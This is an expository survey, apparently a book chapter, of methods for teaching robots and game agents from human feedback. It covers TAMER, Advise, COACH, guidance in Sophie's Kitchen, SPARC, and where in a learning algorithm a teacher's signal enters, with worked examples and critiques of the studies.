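In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) used TAMER on Nexi, a wheeled robot that could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. Nexi chose an action based on its distance and angle from an object that the teacher carried around the room. The teacher held a presentation remote with one button for praise and one for blame. Another button switched learning on and off, and a safety button made the robot stay still.

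Nexi's program predicted the human reward for an action by averaging the feedback the robot had received for that action in the most similar past situations. The less similar the situation, the more the program shrank the feedback from it towards zero. Without this, one or two early punishments might have made the robot avoid an action everywhere.

The robot, Nexi, learned five behaviours with the same program, and only the feedback and the object's movements changed. Learning to go to the object took 27.3 minutes of active training, and learning to keep a conversational distance from it took 9.5. Learning to turn away from the object took 5.9 minutes, and learning to move as if the object were a magnet repelling it took 7.3. The "toy tantrum", in which Nexi turned from side to side unless the object was in front of it, took 4.7 minutes.

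Nearly all the failed sessions came from what Knox and colleagues call transparency problems, in which the teacher judged something different from what the program recorded. For example, Nexi's motors took time to respond whenever it changed its action, so a teacher could praise the movement they saw while the program credited a different action. The researchers lengthened turns to 2.5 seconds and the other actions to 1.5 seconds, so that the teacher had time to see each action and respond.

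The more common problem came from the cameras fixed in the room, which Nexi used to locate the object. When the object left their range, the program went on using its last known position. The teacher, who could see where the object was, blamed the robot for responses that were correct for the old position. Knox and colleagues added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object, and the teacher then taught the remaining four behaviours successfully in consecutive sessions. Some of the improvement may have come from the only teacher, the study's first author, who by then had half a day's more practice and what he considered a better teaching strategy.

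### Advise: counting verdicts as evidence

TAMER's designer has to decide what number "good" stands for. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, avoided this by treating "right" and "wrong" as labels that may be mistaken. Their algorithm, Advise, has one setting for the teacher, the consistency C, which is the probability that a verdict is correct. If Δ is the number of "right" verdicts minus the number of "wrong" ones for an action in a given state, then

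P(the action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Suppose the teacher is correct 80% of the time and has called the left turn "right" three times and "wrong" once. Then Δ is 2 and the probability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. With a teacher who is correct only 55% of the time, the same verdicts give about 60%. If C is 0.5, the probability is always 50%, so the agent ignores the teacher.

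The formula scores each action separately, but Griffith and colleagues also give a version for states with a single right action, where praise for one exit counts against the others. With C at 0.8, each net "right" multiplies an exit's weight by 0.8/0.2, or four. If the left exit has a net score of +2, the right exit −1 and the door 0, their weights are 16, 0.25 and 1, and their probabilities are about 93%, 1% and 6%. The agent then multiplies these by the probabilities it has learned from the environment reward.

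Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. They scored each method on a scale where 0 means no better than learning without a teacher. When the teacher judged every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man, and a method that converted the teacher's judgments into extra reward scored 0.54. When the teacher judged half the actions and was correct 80% of the time, Advise scored higher than the other method in Frogger (0.22 against 0.05) but not in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.17, with wide margins of error). Its advantage therefore depends on the game and on the quality of the feedback.

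The designer also has to estimate C. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 removed most of the benefit. An estimate of 1.0 made learning faster in these two games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a poor policy, especially if feedback is rare.

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, repeated the test with 26 people, who judged the moves in recorded Pac-Man games. Agents that learned with these verdicts, using a C of 0.7, averaged 462 points on one board, compared with 444 for agents with a simulated teacher's verdicts and 426 for agents with none. On another board, the averages were 413, 372 and 354. The people's verdicts helped more because the simulated teacher was based on only one winning strategy and marked good moves from other strategies as wrong. A simulated teacher that accepted more strategies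 might have closed the gap.

The people giving feedback were silent about 30% of the time, and the agents learned faster when the program counted silence as "good". This may not hold elsewhere, because the recorded moves were better than random ones. For the same reason, a program that marked every move "good" did better than one that marked every move "bad". Telling teachers that Pac-Man would take silence as approval made their feedback less useful.

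Advise also assumes that a teacher's errors are independent. Cederborg and colleagues point out that a person who misjudges a move once will probably misjudge it again, so the formula gives repeated verdicts too much weight. And because the games were recordings, the teachers could not raise their standards as a learner improved.

### People judge the same action differently as the learner changes

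MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green cells. After every step, participants set a slider between −50 and 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The dog followed a script regardless of the feedback. Its first two walks differed between groups, but on the third it always took a safe, indirect route. The researchers compared the feedback for the first step of the third walk, which was the same for everyone.

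| First two walks | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Worse: straight through the green cells | 9.8 | 24 |
| The same: safe but indirect | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Better: the shortest safe route | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step if the dog had previously done worse and to blame it otherwise. Such feedback is policy-dependent, meaning it depends on both the action and how the learner usually behaves. TAMER and Advise assume that each action in a given state has one correct judgement, so they treat a change in the teacher's standard as error. Knox and Stone expected teachers to raise their standards, and they used a learning method that could follow gradual changes.

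MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average of the Q-values in state s, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. Suppose turning left at the junction is worth 9, turning right is worth 5 because the storeroom has a back door, and driving at the locked door ends the trip with 0. If the robot nearly always drives at the door, V is about 0 and a right turn has an advantage of about 5. Once the robot has learned to turn left, V is about 9 and the same right turn has an advantage of about −4. A teacher whose feedback follows the advantage praises the right turn at first and blames it later. Their praise for turning left fades as the robot adopts it, because its advantage shrinks towards 0.

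The dog experiment shows that feedback depends on the policy, but the feedback only partly matched the advantage. When a dog always takes the same step, that step has an advantage of zero, so participants in the middle group should have left the slider near the middle if they were judging by advantage. Instead they blamed the dog, slightly more than participants who had seen it get worse, though the difference was not significant. They may have been comparing the dog with the best possible route, or have lost patience after two walks without progress.

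### COACH: changing the policy directly

MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), doesn't predict feedback at all. After the agent takes action a in state s and receives feedback f, it changes its policy by this rule:

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The policy's settings are θ, the learning rate is α, and π(s, a) is the probability that the policy takes action a. Changing the settings in the direction of the gradient ∇π(s, a) makes the action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for common actions getting more feedback simply because they occur more often.

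Suppose the junction robot has an adjustable preference for each exit and uses the standard softmax formula to turn these preferences into probabilities, which start at one third each. With α at 0.5, a single +1 for turning left raises the probability of turning left from 33% to about 45%, and a single −1 instead lowers it to about 23%. Silence counts as 0, so it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

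Actor-critic algorithms normally have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the advantage, which is how much better or worse things went than expected. In COACH, the teacher replaces the critic. If the teacher's feedback equals the advantage on average, the updates lead to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. However, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can behave sub-optimally even with advantage feedback, and proved that a modified version converges.

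MacGlashan and colleagues compared the algorithms in a simulated grid, using three kinds of artificial teacher and 99 runs of each combination.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at the goal, penalties for bad cells | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor, unless feedback also reached earlier actions |
| A verdict on every action | Failed, because it avoided ending the task | Slightly the best | Learned well |
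| The advantage | Mostly poor; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts | 29% of runs never improved | The best |

Each algorithm did best with the kind of feedback its designers had assumed, so the comparison can't show which would work best with people, who may mix all three kinds. COACH was the least fragile, since it handled two kinds well and the third adequately after an adjustment.

### Training the TurtleBot

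The researchers then trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five movements every 0.033 seconds, and the teacher used a game controller to send −1, +1 or +4. To allow for the teacher's reaction time, the program applied each signal to what the robot had done six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier and, with decreasing strength, to everything before that. For −1 and +1, the strength halved with about every 0.45 seconds further back in time. For +4, it took almost four minutes to halve, so one press could reward a whole sequence of actions.

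The robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each:

- following a pink ball
- approaching the ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near
- backing away from the ball when it was near and turning away when it was far
- going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder
- driving to the cylinder

For the last of these, the teacher used a technique from animal training. The robot first learned to follow the ball. The teacher then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave it a single reward of +4 for the whole trip. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

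TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that involved the cylinder, partly because new feedback overwrote what it had learned earlier. In one test, the teacher praised the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near the ball, then praised it for driving forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the teacher praised it once for this, it drove forward. Suppose TAMER had predicted feedback of 4 for staying and 3 for driving. A single +1 is less than the predicted 4, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the prediction for staying falls to 2.5, below the prediction for driving. In COACH, by contrast, any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

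The teacher was again one of the study's authors, who knew to praise improvement and to reduce praise as the robot got better. The training times for COACH are therefore those of a skilled teacher, and an untrained teacher might take much longer.

### From Deep TAMER to 2026

These robots relied on a few measurements or image features that researchers had designed by hand. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced them with a neural network that learned from the screen images of the Atari game Bowling. Before the teaching began, the network learned to compress each pair of images from 51,200 numbers to 100. It also stored all of the roughly 1,000 feedback signals in a session and trained on them repeatedly to learn more from each one. Nine people each taught an agent for 15 minutes, and six of the agents ended up bowling better than their teachers. The original TAMER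 learned nothing useful from the same images.

The teachers tended to wait until the pins fell, two to four seconds after the action that mattered. Warnell and colleagues therefore allowed for delays of up to four seconds, which worked better than an earlier setting that favoured short ones. The wait also means that these teachers were judging results, whereas TAMER assumes that teachers can judge an action by its expected consequences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) similarly gave COACH a neural network, and this version needed a delay of just over one second, compared with 0.2 seconds on the TurtleBot. A designer has to choose the delay again for each task.

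In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), 50 people taught an agent to bowl, search a maze for treasure or chase an opponent. They rated the agent continuously as it acted by moving a mouse pointer up and down a scale, and the agent added each rating to the reward from the environment. Meanwhile, a second network learned to imitate the teacher's ratings, and it took over the rating after ten minutes. The agent's success rate was up to 30% higher than with the same learning algorithm and no teacher.

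This kind of stand-in also copies the teacher's inconsistencies. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) re-examined the ratings from those 50 people and found that similar behaviour often received very different scores, especially in the two maze games. They suggest that people reward any exploration early on but later expect progress towards the goal. This explanation fits the dog experiment, although inattention would also produce inconsistent ratings.

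Their remedy is to compare ratings only with others from the same few seconds. The program takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds, and forms all 45 pairs. For each pair, it records which behaviour the teacher rated higher, or a tie if the ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale. A network then learns rewards that reproduce these preferences. If a teacher's standards rise between the first minute and the eighth, the comparisons within each five-second period still hold. When the teacher's feedback was good, this method worked better than imitating the raw ratings. Combining the networks of many teachers by vote worked across a wider range of teachers, and in the more complex tasks it beat rewards that experts had designed. A household with only one teacher could use the comparisons, but the vote requires several teachers.

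In *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025), children teach a robot "classmate" that runs TAMER by marking each of its answers as correct or incorrect. The robot waits for a verdict after every answer, so the credit assignment problem disappears. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of teaching robot hands, describes evaluation as a way for experts to discard bad examples before a robot learns from them. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used eight participants to test a method that learns rewards from people's ratings of recorded behaviour. It also cites a review of preference-learning methods published between 2012 and 2024, which found that fewer than half had been tried on people other than their inventors.

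### The robot has to act first

In all of these methods, the teacher can judge only what the robot has already done, so the robot still has to find the right exit by trial and error. Generalisation reduces the number of situations in which it has to make mistakes. Nexi, for example, applied a verdict to similar positions of the object. But it kept separate predictions for each action, so it couldn't learn from blame for turning left whether to turn right or move forward.

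Acting before getting feedback can also be dangerous, and Nexi's remote had a safety button to prevent collisions. Knox and colleagues had begun to adapt TAMER so that a robot could show what it intended to do and the teacher could blame a harmful action before it happened. This would make mistakes safer, but the teacher would still have to wait for the robot to propose the right action.

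## What happened when teachers could also point the way?

In the first version of Sophie's Kitchen, players used praise to guide Sophie's next action because they had no other signal for it. In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal proposed giving players a separate signal for guidance, making Sophie look at the objects it was considering, and making it react to blame immediately. Thomaz tested all three changes with players in a 2006 doctoral thesis with the same main title.

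### Marking an object

In the new version, the left mouse button still sent rewards, though players could no longer attach them to particular objects. The right button drew a yellow square, which players could place on an object to direct Sophie's attention to it. The program repeated the following loop:

1. Wait 1.5 seconds for the player to mark an object.
2. If the player marks one, choose at random among the available actions that involve it.
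3. If not, choose by action value, as before.
4. Carry out the action and give the player a moment to send a reward.
5. Use the reward to update the action's value by the ordinary Q-learning rule.

At the start of the cake task, Sophie faces the shelf with empty hands and can take seven actions: pick up any of the five objects, turn left or turn right. If every value is 0, it has a one in seven chance of picking up the bowl. The player marks the bowl, and because only one of the seven actions involves it, Sophie picks it up. The player then sends the full reward of 1. The game subtracts 0.04 for every step that does not finish the cake, leaving 0.96. With Thomaz's learning rate of 0.3, the value of picking up the bowl rises from 0 to 0.288. That is now the highest value in this state, so Sophie can choose the action without a mark next time.

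If the player marks the bowl but sends no reward, the total is −0.04 and the value falls to −0.012. Picking up the bowl now has a slightly lower value than the six actions Sophie has not tried, even though Sophie followed the guidance. The mark affects only Sophie's choice of action and never changes a value itself, so reward is still needed to make the right action a habit. This is called decision biasing, and it is one of several ways a learning algorithm can use a teacher's signal.

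A mark on the bowl at the start works as an instruction because it leaves only one possible action. Other marks allow more than one. If Sophie is holding the spoon in front of the bowl, a mark on the spoon could mean "put it down" or "stir". Players also can't use marks to tell Sophie to turn, because turning involves no object. Ten of the 28 steps in Thomaz's cake recipe are turns, so Sophie had to learn more than a third of the recipe from rewards alone.

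### Guidance from an expert and from ordinary players

Thomaz first trained 20 agents personally, ten with rewards alone and ten with both rewards and guidance. Thomaz gave every action a positive or negative reward in both conditions, and in the guided lessons also marked the right object at every opportunity. The task was simpler than usual and, for example, involved no stirring. These lessons show what guidance can achieve with a nearly ideal teacher. Thomaz then compared 11 ordinary players who could give both rewards and guidance with 17 who could give only rewards.

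| Average per agent | Expert, reward only | Expert, with guidance | Players, reward only | Players, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 6.4 | 4.5 | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions | 151.5 | 92.6 | 816 | 368 |
| Failed trials | 4.4 | 2.3 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Failed trials before the first success | 4.2 | 2.3 | 18.7 | 11.0 |
| Different states visited | 43.5 | 25.9 | 124.4 | 62.7 |

Ordinary players with guidance needed 49% fewer trials and 55% fewer actions than those without it, and had 38% fewer failed trials. Their agents also spent 72.4% of the time in useful states, compared with 60.3% for the other group's agents. Thomaz counted a state as useful if it lay on a route to the cake at most 25% longer than the shortest one. All these differences were statistically significant.

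The comparison between the two groups of players is weaker than it looks from these figures, because Thomaz recruited the guided group afterwards instead of assigning people to groups at random. The later players may have been better teachers. Their version of the game also lacked the earlier option to attach rewards to objects. The program had misread many of those rewards, so removing the option could have helped Sophie learn faster even if nobody had used the yellow square.

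On the other hand, the comparison may understate the benefit of guidance. According to the MIT Media Lab project page *Sophie's Kitchen*, one player in the first study failed to teach Sophie. If the 17 unguided players are the rest of that group, the comparison leaves out the worst unguided lesson. The expert test avoids these problems because the same person taught with and without guidance, though that person had designed the method and expected it to work.

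The number of trials also depends on when people stopped. If every trial ended in success or failure, the unguided players watched Sophie succeed nearly ten times on average, and the guided players fewer than three. Failures after the first success were rare in both groups. So some of the "saved" trials were successful cakes that the guided players didn't wait to see. The number of failures before the first success, which doesn't depend on when the player stopped, fell by 41% with guidance, from 18.7 to 11.

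Guidance also takes time, because the program pauses for 1.5 seconds before every action. Over 368 actions, the pauses add up to about nine minutes. The guided lessons were still shorter if each action took more than about 1.2 seconds, not counting the pause. Most physical robot actions take longer than that, so fewer actions should usually mean a shorter lesson.

### Showing the teacher where help is needed

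Guidance is most useful when the robot has no clear favourite among its actions, but a player can't see the values it has learned for them. In a web version of the game, Sophie therefore spent one second looking at the object of each action with the highest value or close to it. It glanced at a single object before acting if one action was clearly best, but looked from object to object if several were about equally good, which also gave the player more time to mark one.

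Thomaz compared players who saw this gaze with others who could give guidance but did not see it. Players who saw the gaze gave 48% of their guidance when Sophie had three or more equally good options, compared with 36% for the other group. They gave 79% when it had three or fewer, compared with 85%. Both ranges include three options. With only one or two options, the share was 52% for players who saw the gaze and 64% for the others. With four or five, it was 21% and 15%.

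Players therefore gave more of their guidance when Sophie needed it, but the gaze may not be the whole reason. The pause was always the same length in the version without the gaze, but in the version with it, the pause grew with the number of options, which gave players more time to help in the situations that Thomaz counted as uncertain. A version with the same varying pauses but no gaze would show how much the gaze itself matters. The test also did not measure whether the better-timed guidance helped Sophie learn faster.

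A second experiment used Leonardo, a humanoid robot with an expressive face. People taught it the names of three buttons by pointing and speaking, then had it switch them all on. For nine people, Leonardo looked at whatever they pointed to and showed confusion when it had not understood. For another nine, it looked straight ahead except just before an action. People asked Leonardo to point to a button, usually to check what it had learned. Those in the first group did this 1.4 times on average, compared with 6.9 times in the second.

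The whole task took 105 seconds with these cues and 176 without, but the difference was not quite significant (p = .082). In sessions with at least two errors, it took 112 seconds with the cues and 293 without. This second comparison is less reliable because the cues may have affected which sessions had several errors. The teachers gave names and commands, not rewards, so the result is better evidence of how gaze exposes misunderstandings than of how it improves reward learning.

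### Blame as a signal to go back

In the first study, Sophie showed no immediate reaction to blame. Thomaz argues that a person who blames a robot usually means both that the last action was wrong and that the robot should now put it right. The second meaning is a direction, even though the player has only pressed a reward button. *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, built on their earlier finding that people use praise and blame differently.

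In the modified program, a reward below −0.25 lowered the action's value as usual and also made Sophie reverse the action if possible. Sophie could undo a right turn by turning left, and undo picking up an object by putting it down. It could not undo an action that used one object on another, such as pouring flour into the bowl.

Suppose Sophie is holding the eggs and turns towards the oven, and the player sends feedback of −0.8. An ordinary Q-learning agent lowers the value of that turn but is still facing the oven with the eggs in its hand, so it may put them in next, which would end the attempt. The modified agent turns back first, so the player prevents the mistake without having to know or name the right action.

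About 97 people played the web game with either the ordinary or the modified program. With the modified program, average failures fell from 6.94 to 4.37, and failures before the first success fell from 6.4 to 3.87. Sophie needed 165 actions instead of 209 to succeed for the first time (p = .01). The total number of actions fell from 256 to 224, which was not significant (p = .095). Thomaz used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would give a p-value of about .19 for total actions.

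All the savings came before the first success. After it, the modified agents took another 59 actions or so on average, and the ordinary ones about 47. Each reversal uses an action, which may explain part of the difference. The clearer benefit is that Sophie made fewer mistakes, which matters more for a robot that could break something.

These percentages can't show whether undoing or guidance helps more, because the tasks differed. With rewards alone, players needed 256 actions in the web game, where Sophie never had more than five actions to choose from, and 816 in the laboratory.

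Undoing also depends on the player's timing. If the blame arrives one action late, the program reverses the wrong action. Sophie's animated movements and the delay after each one gave players time to react. A robot that acts many times a second, like the TurtleBot, would first have to work out how far back to go.

### When "no" starts a correction

Leonardo's program responded to blame in almost the opposite way. A teacher taught Leonardo a task by asking for one step at a time, such as "press button 1". The program recorded the steps and compared the scene before and after to infer possible goals. When asked to repeat the task, Leonardo acted on the most likely goal, then leaned forward with its ears up and waited for feedback.

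If the teacher said "good", the program counted the performance as evidence for every goal that fitted it. If the teacher said "no" or "not quite", Leonardo stayed where it was and waited for the teacher to lead it through the rest. The program then saved the whole sequence, including the steps the teacher had added, as a new correct example.

Suppose Leonardo has learned "turn the buttons on" from a lesson in which it pressed only the red button because the green one was already on. The next time, both are off. Leonardo presses the red one and waits. The teacher says "not quite" and asks it to press the green one too. The failed attempt and the correction together form one successful example, which shows that the goal involves both buttons.

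Thomaz reasons that when a teacher who has agreed to help with a task says "no", the teacher is both marking the last attempt as wrong and offering to help finish the task. This works only if the teacher stays and knows the missing steps. With Sophie's undo rule, the teacher only has to notice that something is wrong.

The right response depends on the kind of mistake. A robot carrying eggs to the oven should go back, but one that has correctly pressed one of two buttons should continue, since undoing its last action would switch off the right button. A robot cannot tell these cases apart from the word "no" alone. Thomaz concludes that a robot will probably need both responses, but did not build one that could choose between them. She illustrates Leonardo's method with example lessons and does not test it against another way of handling "no".

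### Guidance on a physical robot

Suay and Chernova (2011), in *Effect of human guidance and state space size on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, applied the guidance method from the kitchen game to a Nao, a small humanoid robot. The Nao sat at a table and learned to sort magnetic objects into two cups. It had 11 actions, such as taking a picture, picking up an object with either hand and moving an arm left or right. The teacher watched through a webcam and could send rewards or give guidance by clicking on one of five regions, such as part of the table or one of the robot's shoulders. Clicking a region limited the Nao to between two and five actions, so the teacher could never specify a single action.

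The original way of choosing actions worked badly on the robot, and lessons took more than 80 minutes even for a simple version of the task. In the revised program, the Nao usually took its highest-valued action and occasionally a random one, and the random choices became rarer until they stopped. Suay (2016) gives the full results.

In the small version, the Nao's program classified each object as plain or patterned, which gave 360 possible states. In the large version, it used four visual measurements of each object, which gave 6,480. Two plain magnets of different colours could then look like different kinds of object, so the robot had to learn the right cup for each separately, even though both belonged in the same one. Each lesson ended when the Nao could sort three objects into each cup without help.

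| Average of three lessons | Small, reward only | Small, with guidance | Large, reward only | Large, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 18 | 14 | 55 | 31 |
| Actions | 135 | 82 | 367 | 201 |
| States visited | 22 | 11 | 69 | 43 |

Guidance saved about 22% of the time in the small version and 44% in the large one. Suay concludes that it becomes more useful as the number of states grows. The other measures support this less well. The reduction in actions rose only from 39% to 45%, and the reduction in states visited fell from about 48% to 38%. With three lessons per condition, all taught by Suay, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The results do show that guidance can speed up a physical robot's learning when the teacher knows the system well.

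The teacher's rewards also added up to a positive total in the guided lessons and a negative total in the others, because Nao made fewer mistakes to punish when it was guided. The balance of praise and blame therefore partly reflects how well the robot is doing, which depends on the other signals the teacher can send.

Untrained teachers did much worse in another study in the same thesis. Suay asked 31 people to teach a Nao to clear small crawling toys off a table. The robot could pick up a toy, sweep one towards its other hand or wait. After ten minutes of rewards and guidance, even the best-taught robots had learned the correct action in only about 22% of the 100 states. People's satisfaction was barely related to how much the robot had learned (a correlation of 0.16). Many saw no improvement until the end of the session, and some stopped rewarding the robot or changed how they used rewards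 to get a better response.

The same people taught picking up and sweeping more successfully with Confidence-Based Autonomy, in which the teacher names the correct action when the robot is unsure or has chosen wrongly. But the teacher's signals may not explain all of the difference, because Confidence-Based Autonomy also applied each answer to similar positions on the table, while the reward learner stored a separate value for every square of a grid. Ten minutes of teaching therefore covered much more of the table with Confidence-Based Autonomy.

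### Taking away the reward button

Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested giving teachers full control over the robot's actions and no reward button. They rebuilt Sophie's Kitchen and compared their own method, Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies (SPARC), with interactive reinforcement learning that included rewards, guidance, gaze and undoing.

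In SPARC, Sophie looks at the object or place it intends to act on next. The teacher has two seconds to click on a different one, and Sophie then does what the teacher chose. If the teacher doesn't click, Sophie carries out its own plan. Unlike the earlier guidance, these clicks cover every action, including turns. The program automatically assigns a reward of 0.5 to an action the teacher chooses and 0.25 to one the teacher allows. A replaced action earns nothing because Sophie never carried it out.

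Forty people, most of whom knew little about machine learning or robotics, used both systems for three lessons each. Half started with SPARC and half with the reward system. All received a description of how to bake the cake. After each lesson, Sophie made one attempt alone, and the researchers counted how many of the six stages it completed.

| | Rewards and guidance | SPARC |
|---|---|---|
| Median minutes in the first lesson, for people who started with this system | 16.3 | 9.0 |
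| Median minutes in the third lesson, same people | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| Workload score, same people | 12.9 | 8.95 |
| Expert's average minutes per lesson | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Expert's average failures per lesson | 3.2 | 0 |

SPARC led to significantly better cakes, shorter lessons and fewer failures, whichever system people used first. Sophie completed the whole task after 79 of the 120 SPARC lessons, but only 12.5% of the participants ever taught her the whole task with rewards and guidance. In their last SPARC lesson, more than half the participants taught the whole task without a failure.

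Thirty-eight of the 40 participants preferred SPARC, and half of all 40 gave reasons related to control. But ten found the reward system more natural, some because the robot seemed to think for itself or learn from its mistakes. So when people need a task done, they may not want to use a method that feels like teaching a child.

### How much did the reward button contribute?

On this task, teachers did not need a reward button, because the program could infer rewards from whether they stepped in. Those rewards worked better than the ones people sent themselves. Senft and colleagues attribute most of the reward system's failures to teachers not rewarding correct actions consistently. If a teacher watched Sophie pick up the bowl and did nothing, SPARC added a reward of 0.25, while the reward system applied only the usual step penalty of −0.04. In the reward system, a correct action without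 praise could therefore have a lower value than an action Sophie had never tried.

The rebuilt learning program made this worse. Senft and colleagues wanted anything Sophie learned to come from the teacher, so they removed from both systems the part of Q-learning that passes value back to earlier actions. Every step then needed its own reward, which SPARC supplied automatically but human teachers often did not. The rebuilt Sophie also always took the highest-valued action, whereas Thomaz's version sometimes chose others. Thomaz and Breazeal's players had more experience of machine learning, and nearly all of them succeeded. The low success rate in the rebuilt game is therefore poor evidence about how the original system would work.

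One of the researchers, who rewarded Sophie consistently, taught it successfully in all five lessons with the reward system. Those lessons still took more than seven times as long as lessons with SPARC, and even an expert could not prevent every failure.

We cannot tell how much of SPARC's advantage came from removing the button, because SPARC also let teachers choose every action and showed them each one in advance. Senft and colleagues did not test full control with a reward slider, or automatic rewards with the old, limited guidance. Those two versions would show whether people's rewards add anything once they can name actions, and how much of the improvement comes simply from rewarding every step.

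SPARC still uses rewards. The stored values let Sophie continue from any state it has already visited and skip detours that the teacher made. They also let the teacher do less as the lesson goes on. More than a third of the participants (37.5%) watched Sophie complete the whole task without a single command before they ended the lesson. The 79 successful lessons contained 47 different ways of baking the cake, so the program was learning each teacher's method.

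The program treats silence as approval, so the teacher must pay attention. If the teacher looks away while Sophie suggests a bad move, the program rewards the move, and the teacher has to correct it later. Two such errors can trap Sophie in a loop, such as turning left and then right again, until the teacher breaks it.

SPARC also suits this task because the teachers already knew the recipe. A teacher who can't name a better action can't reject the planned one, so after two seconds the robot carries it out and the program rewards it.

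## Where in the learning algorithm should each signal enter?

In SPARC, a teacher's click changed both Sophie's next action and the stored values, while the yellow square in Thomaz's game affected only the next action. Najar and Chetouani sort teaching methods by where in the learning algorithm the person's signal takes effect. An agent uses rewards to work out action values, derives a policy from those values and uses the policy to make decisions. A teacher's signal can change the rewards (reward shaping), the values (value shaping), the policy (policy shaping) or the decision itself (decision biasing). The entry point determines how much a single "good" or "left" changes the robot's behaviour, and for how long.

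### One junction, four places

Suppose the robot at the three-way junction has action values of 0.2 for left, 0.5 for right and 0.4 for forward. It usually takes the exit with the highest value, which is right. On one visit it turns left, and the teacher says "good", which the program records as f = 1. The learning rate α is 0.5. The turn earns no environment reward, and the discounted value of the left corridor is 0.2, so without praise the value of turning left would stay at 0.2.

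The last row of the table shows what happens if the teacher says "left" before the robot moves.

| Where the signal enters | Rule | Immediate effect | After the teacher leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | R′ = R + f | Q(left) = 0.2 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.2 − 0.2) = 0.7 | One left turn without praise lowers it to 0.45, and the robot goes back to turning right |
| Action values | Q ← Q + α(f − Q) | Q(left) = 0.2 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.6 | It stays at 0.6 if the robot learns only from praise. If environment reward also changes it, one left turn lowers it to 0.4 |
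| Policy | w ← w + αf | The probability of turning left rises from 28% to 39% | It stays at 39% until later learning changes the policy |
| Decision | a = the action the teacher names | The robot turns left, but no stored number changes | The robot turns right, as before |

With reward shaping, Q-learning treats praise like any other reward and passes it back to earlier places. If the discount factor is 0.9, driving towards the junction was worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 before the praise, and its value now moves towards 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, although the teacher was judging only the turn. At the junction, the effect fades quickly once the praise stops. Even if the teacher praises left turns until their value levels off at 1.2, two turns without praise lower it to 0.45, and right becomes the better choice again. With a learning rate of 0.1, this would take 12 turns.

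Value shaping treats praise as a direct estimate of an action's value. Dorigo and Colombetti did this in 1994 by setting the discount factor to 0, which removes the value of the next place from the update. This is a problem when the robot also learns from environment reward, because one number then represents two different quantities. Najar and Chetouani note that a Q-value also reflects how close the robot is to its goal, while praise for an action concerns only that action. They warn that learning may therefore fail to converge.

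Policy shaping avoids this by keeping the policy separate from the action values. In the example, the robot's preferences for the three exits, w, start at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, which softmax turns into probabilities of 28%, 38% and 34%. Praise raises the preference for left to 0.7 without changing the action values. Convergent COACH also changes the policy directly, but its rule lowers the other two preferences as well, so the probability of left would reach 40%. If environment reward later trains the same policy, the effect of the praise fades gradually. A left turn is worth 0.2, about 0.15 less than the new policy's average of 0.35, so each left turn lowers the preference for left by only about 0.08.

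Decision biasing is the simplest option and the easiest to undo. The robot learns from an instruction used this way only through what happens when it obeys. If the dock is just around the corner and gives a reward of 1, the value of turning left rises to 0.2 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.6, and the robot will turn left without help next time. If the corridor is as poor as the robot thought, the value stays at 0.2. Praise cannot bias the decision directly, because it comes after the robot has made it.

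The word "left" can also enter at the other three points. Clouse and Utgoff's 1992 method turned an instruction into a reward, so once the robot obeys, the arithmetic is the same as for praise. With value or policy shaping, the program can raise the number for left as soon as the teacher speaks, even if the robot then goes elsewhere. The program can also treat the instruction as a ranking. Maclin and colleagues' 2005 method accepts advice of the form "in this situation, prefer action a to action b". To satisfy "prefer left to right", the program only has to raise the value of left above 0.5.

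### Using a signal once or modelling the teacher

In the table, the program applies each signal once and then discards it. Najar and Chetouani call this model-free shaping. In model-based shaping, the program first learns a model that predicts the teacher's signals and then uses the predictions. TAMER's function Ĥ(s, a) is such a model.

Suppose all of TAMER's predictions at the junction start at 0 and the praise raises the one for left to 0.5. In a method called action biasing, the robot adds these predictions to its action values only when it chooses:

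a = the action with the highest Q(s, a) + β Ĥ(s, a)

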